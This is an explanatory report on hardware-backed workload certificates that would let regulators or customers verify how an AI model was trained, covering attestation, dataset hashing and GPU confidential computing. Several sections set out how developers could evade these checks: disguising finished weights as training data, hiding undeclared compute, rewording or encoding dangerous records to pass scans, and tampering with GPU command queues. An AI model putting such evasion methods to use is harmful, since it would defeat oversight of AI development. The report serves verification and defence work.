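# Hardware-backed workload certificates: tying AI models and their outputs to training data and procedures

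## What a workload certificate is and what it can claim

A hardware-backed workload certificate is a signed record of one computation. It ties together the code that ran, the data that went in, the result that came out and the state of the machine at the time. A chip signs the record with a secret key stored inside it, where the machine's owner cannot reach it. In AI, the computation may be the training of a model, a later round of fine-tuning, a safety evaluation or a single answer to a user. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for one way states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but the same record could serve a customer who buys a model or a regulator who approves one. A training certificate covers a run that produced or changed a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and an output certificate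 covers one answer. The prover is the party that makes a claim about its own model or run, and the verifier is the party that checks it.

### Why a developer's account is hard to check

At present, outsiders have to take a company's word for how it trained a model. The European Union and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Orr (2026) describes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. But developers write these summaries themselves, and nobody outside the company can compare them with the training run. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, write that a provider could present a false or partial training set and there would be no way to tell. They add that training a working model involves unplanned changes and extra rounds, which a company under competitive pressure has strong reason to leave out of its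 account.

Open releases provide less evidence of how a model was trained than one might expect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases of models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Companies with closed models disclose even less. When Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve (a measure of how well the raw model predicts text) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. He was responding to a similar release by OpenAI. Even complete disclosure would not settle how a model was trained. Aguirre and Millet note that two runs with identical code and data can end in different weights, so a sceptic who repeated the training could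 not expect to reproduce the original weights.

### What happens in a training run

A language model learns from tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. The training program takes a batch of token sequences, has the model predict each next token, measures the error, and computes for every weight the direction in which a small change would reduce that error. A component called the optimizer turns those directions into new weights, and keeps some running averages of its own from step to step, the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one such update as a function:

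(weights, optimizer state, batch) → (new weights, new optimizer state)

A run is a long sequence of these updates. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume. The second training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, consisted of 23,852 updates on about 2.1 million tokens each. After such stages, developers usually train the model further on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates part of its own training data during training.

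Large models take far more work. Consider one with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) that trains on 15 trillion tokens, using 16,384 accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs. Suppose that each accelerator delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, meaning arithmetic that the training needs and not the chip's advertised peak. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token: two for the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and four for working out the corrections. The total is then

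6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The whole cluster performs about 6.55 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the run takes about 961,000 seconds, or about 11 days, and uses 4.4 million chip-hours. The finished weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

### What the finished weights reveal

There would be little need for a certificate if people could read the training data from those 140 gigabytes. The usual way to try is membership inference, which tests whether the model gives a document a higher probability than it would have without training on that document.

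In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tried such tests under unusually favourable conditions. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to include in a rerun of OLMo's second stage and left the other out. The Allen Institute's own run had started from the same random seed and used identical data apart from the inserted documents, so it showed almost exactly what the model would have been without them. Outsiders will never have such a close comparison model. Even with it, when the researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. Tests without a comparison model did little better than guessing.

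Detection is easier with more documents. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the 5% significance level, though this also requires a close comparison model and similar documents known to be unused. Repetition helps too. Most documents became individually detectable somewhere between four and eight exposures. The model tested had one billion parameters, and larger models may differ. Still, the results suggest that a publisher with a big archive could find evidence in the weights that a model trained on it, but that a regulator could not use the weights to find out what else the model trained on.

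Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a positive test is convincing only if one knows how often the test would come out positive for a model that never saw the document. Outsiders cannot find this rate for a large commercial model, because they do not know the rest of the training set and cannot afford to retrain the model without the document. Zhang and colleagues accept three substitutes: marker texts ("canaries") planted in the data beforehand, watermarks in the data, and training text that an investigator gets the model to reproduce. Any of these can show that data was used in training, but failing to find them does not rule it out.

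Even in principle, inspecting a model's weights cannot always reveal how it was trained. In the standard training method, each update depends on its batch only through the average of the corrections computed from its examples, so a different batch with the same average produces the same new weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that such substitutes, which it calls forging examples, exist under realistic assumptions about how people collect datasets. Where they exist, more than one training history is compatible with the weights, so evidence of the real one has to come from the training process while it is running.

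### Hashes, signatures and a key inside a chip

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated one. For a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so 32 bytes can stand for the whole of the example model. A hash can also serve as a commitment: the prover publishes it, keeps the data secret, and cannot later substitute other data. (If the data are easy to guess, the prover mixes in a random number first; otherwise a verifier could simply hash guesses until one matched.)

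The rule for what to hash matters as much as the hash function. Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* against leaving the order of a model's values vague, or hashing the weights too early in loading, before the software rounds them to fewer bits. Either mistake can give two significantly different models the same hash, even if the hash function is secure.

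The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. The signature shows who signed the message but not whether the message is true. A developer could sign the hash of its weights together with the hash of a respectable dataset it never used, and the signature would still be valid. It would only keep the developer from changing its claim later.

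Hardware-backed certificates therefore rely on a key that the developer does not control. During manufacture, the chip maker places a secret key in the chip, and this key certifies the keys that sign reports. A chain of certificates links those signing keys to the maker. The component that holds the secret key is the root of trust, on which every later check depends. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains such a key, or can certify one, can produce valid reports of computations that never took place.

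The chip has to control what the key signs, because a key that signed whatever its owner gave it would be no improvement. It does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the machine's owner and from the operating system. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a TEE's two main properties are isolation, which keeps outside software from reading or altering what happens inside, and remote attestation, which gives a distant party signed evidence of which program is running. Early TEEs suited small, specially written programs. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual computer in the same way, including its operating system, so it can run ordinary AI software.

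Mike Bursell, the director of an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, shows why attestation is necessary with an example in his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. Someone who doesn't trust a host asks it to run a program in a TEE, and the host replies that it has done so. The reply is worthless because it comes from the party that person already distrusts.

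What he needs instead is a measurement: a hash of the loaded code that the hardware records. In a measured start-up, the system hashes each stage of software before that stage takes control, and the chip folds every hash into a register that software can add to but not rewrite:

new register value = H(old register value, H(next stage))

Changing any stage changes the final value. The chip then issues an attestation report, which contains the measurements, the versions of the firmware (the device's low-level software) and a free field where the program inside the TEE can put its own data. The chip signs the report with a key that its maker has certified. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved code should produce.

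That free field makes a certificate about training possible. The hardware measures the program, and the program hashes the dataset as it reads it, trains the model, hashes the resulting weights and writes the hashes into the field. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) argue for Intel's version of the TEE that if a verifier knows from the code that a program issues reports only for particular computations, a valid report shows that the computation took place and gave the stated result. The chip does not distinguish datasets or models from other data, so a verifier who trusts those entries is trusting the program, and therefore whoever reviewed it.

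### The certificate as a formula

Bursell remarks that a certificate is really just a signed piece of information. For a training run, the information is this:

**Certificate = Sign(key; H(code), H(dataset), H(configuration), H(weights), hardware state)**

Only software inside the TEE can use the *key*, and the chip's root of trust backs it. The key need not be the chip's permanent one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a design by the company EQTY in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a session key together with a record of the software loaded at the start. The session key then signs the data and code that arrive later.

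*H(code)* identifies the exact training program and the libraries it relies on. To a verifier who has never seen the program, the hash is an arbitrary string, so someone must have read the source and confirmed that it produces this hash. *H(dataset)* identifies the exact data the program read but does not reveal the data's content or origin.

*H(configuration)* covers the choices set outside the code: the model's architecture, learning rate, number of updates, and random seed. It should also cover the starting weights. Otherwise, a developer can start from a model with any training history, train it for an hour on unobjectionable text, and get a correct certificate that covers only that hour.

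*H(weights)*, the hash of the model's weights, identifies the resulting model. Anyone with a copy of a model can hash its weights and check whether the hash matches the one in the certificate. Even one more round of fine-tuning changes the hash, so the certificate does not apply to the fine-tuned model.

The *hardware state* records which devices took part, what firmware they ran, and what security mode they were in. The mode matters because a report from a chip in debugging mode, for example, should not be trusted. In the example run, this entry must cover 16,384 accelerators and the processors that direct them. A few unlisted machines would be enough to invalidate it. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which compliant chips work alongside others that keep no log, so data and instructions can enter the run unrecorded. One of their remedies is for the chips to check one another's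 credentials before working together.

A certificate's trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the certificate to be true. Prototypes exist for fine-tuning and for small models, but researchers have published many attacks on the TEEs that these prototypes rely on. This section covers what a verifier may conclude from a certificate if the signature is genuine and the hardware is sound.

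### Kinds of claim and what each assumes

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide the properties that a chip's certificates might establish into three classes, according to the equipment each requires:

- **Compute accounting** measures how much computation a run used. It needs meters on the chip, for clock cycles or some similar quantity, and a protected key to sign the readings.
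- **Workload classification** separates AI work from other work, or training from deployment. It relies on outward signs such as the number of accelerators, steady use near peak speed and the pattern of traffic between chips.
- **Detailed workload verification** concerns the model or the dataset itself, for instance whether the data contain weapons material or whether an evaluation took place. It needs a TEE or something like it, so that a check can run on code and data that the verifier never sees.

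This division is meant for builders. A verifier cares more about the conclusion, and conclusions that need the same equipment can differ a good deal in what else has to be true. Sorted by conclusion, claims fall into five kinds, given here with an example of each for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Claim | Instance | Class in O'Gara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | These weights came from this code and these 15 trillion tokens | Detailed workload verification |
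| Property | At least 5% of the tokens are in French | Detailed workload verification |
| Quantity | Training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations | Compute accounting |
| Output | This answer came from the model with this hash | Detailed workload verification |
| Negative | Training used nothing from a given archive | Detailed workload verification, with support from the other two |

**Identity.** The claim that certain weights came from certain code and data assumes that the program really trains on what it reads. Baker and colleagues imagine a prover who encodes finished weights in the "data" and submits "training" code that overwrites the model's weights with them. Every hash in the resulting certificate would be correct, but the verifier would still be wrong about where the model came from. The real training text could similarly be disguised inside a harmless-looking input. A code reviewer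 therefore has to rule out any route from input to weights other than genuine updates. However, the problem that Aguirre and Millet raised about retraining does not apply here, because the claim is about one run that took place, whether or not a second run would produce the same weights.

**Property.** To certify a feature of a dataset, a program in a TEE computes the feature and signs it together with the dataset's hash. Duddu and colleagues do this for distributions, such as the ratio of men to women in a set of records. If the same hash appears in a training certificate, the verifier can conclude that the model trained on data with that feature. The verifier must also assume that the computation measures what they care about. This is straightforward for counting labelled records, but deciding whether a text is dangerous requires a classifier, which will make mistakes that carry over into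 the certificate. Some features, such as whether the data came from the stated source, can't be computed from the file at all. For these, Duddu and colleagues add a second root of trust beside the chip maker, an outside body that signs a statement about the dataset on its own authority.

The same technique works for models as well as data. A program can run a test set through a model and sign the score together with the hashes of both. Baker and colleagues caution that even robust proof that a model scores below some limit on a risk evaluation does not establish that the limit protects anyone. That question requires separate analysis, as it does for all such scores.

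**Quantity.** A certificate can support a claim about the amount of computation in two ways. The measured program can report the number of parameters and tokens, from which the verifier calculates the total as above, or a meter on the chip can count cycles. The two results will not match exactly, because the meter also counts cycles during waiting and failed steps.

The further assumption depends on whether the claim sets a minimum or a maximum. One accurate record is enough to support "at least 6 × 10²⁴ operations", but "fewer than 10²⁵" needs assurance that there are no other records. This matters under the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The example run used 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but the same cluster could perform the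 remaining 3.7 × 10²⁴ in six and a half days. A developer who certified the 11 days and did not disclose an extra week of training would still hold a valid certificate.

An **output certificate** signs the hashes of the model, the input and the output together. Without one, Aguirre and Millet observe, users would have no way to notice if a provider had one model audited and then served another. This works only if the recorded input is the whole input and the measurement covers everything else that shapes the answer. Real systems add hidden instructions to the user's question, filter the result and change behaviour according to settings. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service: feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments all have to be part of the measurement. If one is missing,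 an operator can alter the service without breaking any cryptography. An output certificate also does not show whether the answer is correct.

**Negative claims** (that something did not happen) are the hardest to prove. Liu and Sharma separate queries about whether a sample was in the training data from queries about whether it was absent. One entry in an authentic record is enough to prove presence, but proving absence takes the entire record. For a finished model, that record has to cover every run in its ancestry, including the one that produced its starting weights. If the verifier objects to indirect use, the record may also have to cover the training data of any other model whose output went into the dataset.

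*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three things a developer might demonstrate through a TEE: that it ran a certain safety evaluation with a certain result, that training did not use a prohibited dataset, and that total computation stayed under a threshold. The first is a positive claim about a single event. The other two are claims about everything the developer did to the model, and they assume completeness, meaning that no relevant computation is missing from the certified record. Baker and colleagues build their verification scheme around this distinction. A verifier must establish that declared uses of computing are accurately reported and comply with the rules, and separately that no large undeclared uses exist. Narrow positive claims can require less of this work.

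Workload classification is mainly useful for computing time that the certificates don't cover. Suppose the certificates account for 11 days of a cluster's month and the chips were busy for another nine. The verifier then needs to know whether the chips spent those nine days on weather forecasting or more training. Outward signs can help, but O'Gara and colleagues expect evasion. A developer can add pointless computation to blur the pattern, or split the work among several data centres and cloud companies so that nobody sees all of it.

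Even a complete record of the training data would not settle what counts as the same data. Banaei and colleagues faced this question when they needed documents that OLMo had not been trained on. They searched the full 8.3-tebibyte training set, which few verifiers will have, for verbatim overlaps of 40 words or more, and removed 156 candidate documents. They note that shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases may have remained.

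## Fixing the dataset so that a certificate can name it

A training certificate identifies its dataset by a hash, and there are several ways to compute one. The method determines whether a verifier can check a single document without receiving the rest, and whether the developer can swap data during the run. The example model trains on 15 trillion tokens, split into about 3.7 billion records of 4,096 tokens each. At four bytes per token, each record takes up 16 kilobytes and the whole dataset takes up 60 terabytes.

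### One hash or a tree of hashes

The simplest method treats the dataset as one long file and hashes it. Real datasets consist of many files, so Duddu and colleagues hash each file, list the hashes in a manifest, and use the manifest's hash to identify the whole directory. Both methods produce a 32-byte hash. But someone who wants to confirm that one article is in the dataset needs all 60 terabytes to recompute a single hash, and few developers would share them.

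A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes every record separately to get the leaves of the tree, then hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, then pairs up those results, and continues until one value is left, the root:

leaf *i* = H(*i*, record *i*)  
parent = H(left child, right child)

The certificate contains the root. Including the index *i* in each leaf also fixes the position of every record. *OVIG* (2026) does this in a scheme for checking training by replaying parts of it.

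The example's 3.7 billion leaves fall between 2³¹ and 2³², so the tree has a depth of 32. To prove that a record is in the dataset, the developer supplies the record, its index and one neighbouring hash from each level. The verifier hashes the record, then combines the result with each neighbouring hash in turn, hashing again each time. After 32 such steps, the result should match the root. The 32 hashes in this inclusion proof are 32 bytes each, or 1,024 bytes in total. A dataset a thousand times larger would add only ten more hashes. The developer has to store the full tree, which takes up about 234 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of the data.

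Each proof reveals the hash of a neighbouring record, so every leaf needs its own random number to stop anyone from working out the record by guessing. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, hides the contents of its commitments in the same way.

To prove that a record is absent, the developer can build another tree with the leaves sorted by hash. If the record's hash would fall between two adjacent leaves, the record is not in the tree. This rules out only an exact copy of the record. If the records are 4,096-token training sequences, one may contain the end of one article and the beginning of another, so a newspaper cannot reproduce its hash from its own archive. The newspaper needs a tree whose leaves are whole documents in their original form, and a certificate that connects that tree to the training sequences.

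### Reading from a disk the developer controls

A TEE protects its memory but not the disk. If the dataset fits into protected memory, the program can hash it while loading it and then use only the copy in memory. Duddu and colleagues do this with a wrapper around Python's function for opening files.

A sixty-terabyte dataset will not fit in memory, so training libraries leave large datasets on disk and fetch records as they need them, usually in random order because a fixed order can bias the model. This makes a hash computed in advance unreliable, since the host could return a different record during training from the one the program hashed. To establish what data it trained on, the program has to hash each record when it arrives.

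It could chain those hashes together in order of arrival, but every random order would then give a different result, and none would match a published reference value. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, solve this with a multiset hash. A multiset is a collection in which the order of the items doesn't matter but the number of copies does. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, invented these functions to detect tampering with a computer's memory. PAL\*M uses their multiplicative version:

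multiset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record *n*, *n*) mod *q*

Here *h* turns a record and its index into a large number, and *q* is a 2,048-bit prime. The program starts with a running value of 1. For each record it reads, it multiplies the running value by the record's number and keeps only the remainder after division by *q*, so it stores only one running value of 256 bytes.

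As a small example, suppose *q* is 101 and three records hash to 5, 7 and 12. Their product is 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by *q*, regardless of the order in which the program reads the records. If the host replaces the last record with one that hashes to 13, the remainder becomes 51.

Including the index in each hash also exposes a host that supplies every record exactly once but in the wrong order. If the program requests record 17 and the host returns record 99, the program multiplies by h(record 99, 17). That number does not belong in the correct product, so the final value comes out wrong.

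A developer could still cheat by finding a different collection with the same product. Clarke and colleagues prove that this is infeasible if h behaves like a random function and discrete logarithms are hard to compute, meaning that nobody given numbers *g* and *y* in the same arithmetic can practically find the *x* for which *g*ˣ = *y*. They also describe three functions that need less computation. Two require a secret key, which is awkward when outsiders have to recompute the hash, and the third needs no key but produces much longer hashes.

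Events in December 2026 reduced confidence in the discrete-logarithm assumption. US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several algorithms. The NSA's guidance does not describe any of them as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are likely broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already called for larger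 curves and keys.

This matters for a faster variant of the multiset hash that Chantasantitam and colleagues tested, which uses P-256 instead of the large prime and cut hashing time by 47%. Builders would do better to avoid this variant until the details are public. The large-prime version relies on discrete logarithms in a different setting, which is not covered in any of these accounts, but a large enough quantum computer would break both versions. A Merkle tree depends only on an ordinary hash function.

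A dataset commitment also has to remain secure for years. A developer who learned to find collisions in 2035 could claim that a multiset hash from 2026 stood for some other dataset. PAL\*M has a certificate that offers some protection, although it is meant for verifiers whose reference value is an ordinary hash. A program in the TEE reads the dataset, computes an ordinary hash and a multiset hash, and has the chip sign the pair.

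The multiset hash took between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds per record regardless of what the program then did with the record, so the relative slowdown depends on the task. With hashing, training GPT-2, a small language model, went from 401 to 425 minutes, but computing simple statistics over the same collection of books went from 332 to 577 minutes. At 2.4 milliseconds per record, hashing the example run's 3.7 billion records would take one processor core about 2,400 hours, or keep nine cores busy throughout the 11 days, which is negligible next to the 16,384 accelerators. The machines can divide the work, since multiplying their partial products gives the hash of the whole dataset.

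A Merkle tree also works when records are read in random order. The program fetches the 32 neighbouring hashes along with each record, which adds about 6% to the data read, and checks the record against the root before using it. It therefore detects a substituted record immediately, whereas with a multiset hash it can do so only after the last record, when the developer has already paid for the run. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a tree when a run uses only part of a dataset, because their method requires reading every record exactly once.

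| | Single hash | Merkle tree | Multiset hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in the certificate | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 256 bytes |
| Needed to prove that one record is included | The whole dataset | The record and 1,024 bytes | The whole dataset |
| Random reading from an untrusted disk | Unsafe | Safe; the program checks each record on arrival | Safe; the check comes after a full pass |
| Mathematical assumption | A sound hash function | A sound hash function | A sound hash function and hard discrete logarithms |

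A multiset hash does not fix the order of training. Two runs that read the same records in different orders have the same dataset hash but generally produce different models, and Chantasantitam and colleagues note that order can affect properties such as fairness. A developer might save certain material for the final updates, where it may have more influence. The index stops the host from returning the wrong record, but the training program can still request the records in any order.

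The remedy is to derive the order from something in the certificate. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), anyone can recompute which records belong to a batch from a seed and the training step number. *OVIG* likewise lets both the developer and the checkers work out the batches before training starts. If the developer picks the seed, it can try many and keep the one it prefers. Taking the seed from a public random number drawn after the developer commits to the dataset would prevent this.

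### From raw text to training sequences

Before training a model on a web crawl, developers filter the text, remove duplicates, turn it into tokens, decide how much of each source to use, and often add text written by other models. The hash of the resulting token sequences has no visible relation to the hash of the crawl, so a verifier who cares about the original documents needs a certificate for each step in between.

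PAL\*M defines a certificate for preprocessing. The program hashes the dataset it reads, transforms it, hashes the result and puts both hashes in the attestation report. If the output hash of one certificate equals the input hash of the next, the two form a chain. On one hundredth of the book collection, hashing raised preprocessing time from 236 to 379 seconds, but a developer only has to do this once per dataset and can reuse the certificate in every later run.

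The certificate must cover the inputs specific to each step. A filter usually depends on a classifier and a threshold, and changing either changes what gets through. Deduplication compares documents across the entire dataset, so certifying each slice separately would not rule out duplicates between slices. It also determines which copy is kept, and therefore which source and licence stay attached to the text. For tokenising, the certificate must include the tokenizer's vocabulary file, because an altered file could turn a harmless sentence into a sequence of tokens that normally stands for something else.

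Mixing determines how often the model trains on each source. Developers may repeat an encyclopedia several times and use only a fraction of a web crawl. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* assigns records to bins, such as languages, and proves that the number drawn from each bin stays within a quota. PAL\*M needs to read each record once, so the developer could write out the repeated records as separate entries with their own indices and certify the enlarged dataset.

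Generating synthetic text is the hardest step to cover. The program runs another language model, and its inputs are that model's weights, the prompts and the random seed. A developer that runs the generating model itself can certify all of these, but one that buys the text from another company depends on the seller for a certificate. Either way, the generating model's own training data stays unknown unless that model also has a training certificate.

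All these links depend on the program doing what its source code says, and an attack is easy to hide in web text. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group as PAL\*M, points to security flaws in widely used machine-learning libraries. An attestation report describes the software as it was when it started. If a malicious record exploits a flaw and changes other data after the program has hashed them, the report still looks correct. The researchers built a monitor that checks writes to memory and certain jumps in the program, then records in the report whether it detected a violation. With the monitor, requests to decision trees took 1.07 times as long on average, and requests to small neural networks 2.13 times. Nobody has yet shown how much it would slow a pipeline that processes terabytes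 of text.

### What the bytes contain

A matching hash proves that two parties have the same bytes, but most people who ask about training data want to know whether the developer had a licence, whether the people described in the data consented, or whether the data include private details or instructions for making weapons. Labels attached to the data could give this information. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* puts each record's source and licence into its leaf of the Merkle tree, which prevents the developer from changing them later, but the hash is valid even if they were false from the start.

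If a program can compute the answer from the data, a TEE can certify the result. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a general service for this, built at Nokia Bell Labs. A dataset's owner checks the attestation of a small controller program, which runs in its own TEE, then uploads the dataset and a scanning program. The controller passes both to a confidential virtual machine, which hashes them, runs the scan without network access or the ability to change the data, and hashes the results. The controller then signs all the hashes. It created its signing key when it started, and its attestation report authenticates the matching public key, so buyers and auditors can still check the certificate after the machines have shut down. They never see the dataset, but they can read the scanning program, which must be public.

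How long a scan takes depends on what it looks for. Counting the distinct system prompts (standing instructions to a model) in a 3.2-gigabyte dataset of conversations took under three minutes. Counting licences and the languages of comments in 6.2 gigabytes of program code took almost three hours. At those speeds, one machine would need between 35 days and about three years to scan the example's 60 terabytes, although many machines could share the work. The scan counts the licences given in the files, so the count will be wrong if someone copied code into a project and put the wrong licence on it.

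A verifier must also check that the right program produced the claim. Duddu and colleagues give the verifier a list of approved programs, identified by their measurements, and the claims each may produce. If a program is approved only for reporting the ratio of men to women in a dataset, the verifier won't accept any other claim from it.

Scanning a dataset cannot show where the data came from or whether people consented to its use, so those claims need signed statements from outside bodies, which Duddu and colleagues allow for. A hospital, for example, could sign the hash of a set of records and state that the patients had agreed to their use for training, but the verifier would then have to trust the hospital.

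*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Props, a way to automate part of this. An oracle service fetches data from an approved website, including pages behind a login, and proves which site the data came from. The data then go straight into a TEE for training, and the final certificate names the source. This could show that a medical record came from a particular hospital's website. People still have to judge whether the record is accurate and whether the patient understood what they were agreeing to.

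### How a scan can fail

A classifier's mistakes carry over into the certificate, and on a large dataset there are many of them. Even a very good classifier, one that catches 99% of dangerous records and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, would raise 3.7 million false alarms on 3.7 billion records. An honest developer could therefore never get a certificate that the raw data raised no alarms, but could realistically get one that every flagged record was removed. If the data originally held 10,000 dangerous records, about 100 would remain, and rescanning the cleaned dataset with the same classifier would find none of them.

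These figures also hold only if nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Because CACTEE's scanning programs are public, a developer could run the classifier privately and reword each dangerous record until it passed. A regulator could keep its classifier secret, but then the developer could not check whether the program leaks the data. Limiting the output to pass or fail would reduce that risk, but the regulator would learn very little.

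Encoding is an easier way around a scan. A search for dangerous phrases will miss them if they are written in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), in a simple cipher or in a language the classifier handles badly. If a later preprocessing step turns them back into plain text, the model trains on what the scan was meant to exclude. A scan for dangerous content should therefore run on the final training sequences, after a certified tokenizer has converted them back into text. This scan can still miss text that stays encoded, and a model can learn a simple cipher from enough examples. A scan could reject anything that does not look like ordinary language, but it would also reject a lot of legitimate code and data.

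Paraphrase creates the opposite problem, because Banaei and colleagues' search for shared passages of 40 words or more would miss an article that a language model had rewritten, and rewriting a whole archive is now cheap. A search for a particular publisher's work should therefore run on the raw documents. A developer who wants to certify both the origin and the content of its data needs scans at both ends of the pipeline, with an unbroken chain of certificates between them.

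A Merkle tree also lets the verifier check the data without relying on a classifier. After the developer publishes the root, the verifier picks records at random, and the developer has to provide them, with their inclusion proofs, so that people can read the records. For 3,000 records of the example dataset, the records and proofs come to about 52 megabytes. If the readers find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than one record in a thousand is bad, but that could still mean millions of bad records, up to about 3.7 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 dangerous records, the readers would have to read about 1.1 million.

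## Certifying a training run

Once a developer has fixed its dataset, it can train on the data inside protected hardware, which then signs the result. The simplest case is one confidential virtual machine with one GPU. PAL\*M handles this case with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor that has Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. NVIDIA publishes little about how the GPU protects itself, so much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which recorded the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and compared it with the company's patents.

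### Starting the processor and the GPU

The machine's owner chooses the disk image the virtual machine starts from, and could pick one with a back door. TDX does not prevent this, but it measures the image before launch, so the substitution would show in every later report. After launch, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the owner never has.

A measured start-up records whatever software loads, but the GPU's secure boot runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The H100 contains three small processors for control and security, which start one after another. Code in the chip's permanent memory checks the first processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it as well. The first processor then verifies the software for the second, which manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the virtual machine. The third decrypts incoming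 data and, as far as Gu and colleagues could tell, produces the attestation report. The second appears to start the third, but they could not observe this because it happens inside the chip.

The GPU's root of trust is a unique device key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses the device key to sign a certificate for it. A GPU that started with different firmware would therefore have a different attestation key.

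### The encrypted link and the GPU's report

Data travels between the processor and the GPU over PCIe, a connection that the machine's owner can tap. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine therefore use an industry protocol called SPDM to agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. Each channel also keeps a counter, which stops the host from replaying old messages.

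Data are no longer encrypted once they are in the GPU's own memory. A firewall protects them, and memory in the same package as the chip is difficult to probe. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by using the host to read all 4.2 million addresses in the GPU's control space. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not explained what they all do.

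The virtual machine now requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key, and a chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The checking software in the virtual machine uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked, then downloads signed lists of reference values and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

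At this point, the virtual machine has established that it is connected to a genuine NVIDIA GPU running approved firmware. The GPU's report contains nothing about models or datasets, so the program in the virtual machine has to add that information. The verifier also has to trust the link that carries the program's instructions to the GPU.

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in that link. The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but not the pointers that mark the next command in the queue, so a malicious host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. They could not assess the most important path for a training certificate, which carries datasets, weights and the GPU's own programs, because NVIDIA keeps that part of its software closed.

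### Training and signing

The program hashes the training configuration, the model architecture and the tokenizer separately. It hashes the dataset either while loading it into memory or record by record during training. Batches then pass through the staging buffer to the GPU. This route is slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports about 10 gigabytes per second at best on newer B200 GPUs, because one processor core does the encryption for each GPU. Training text needs far less. The example run reads 60 terabytes in 11 days, or about 62 megabytes per second across the whole cluster.

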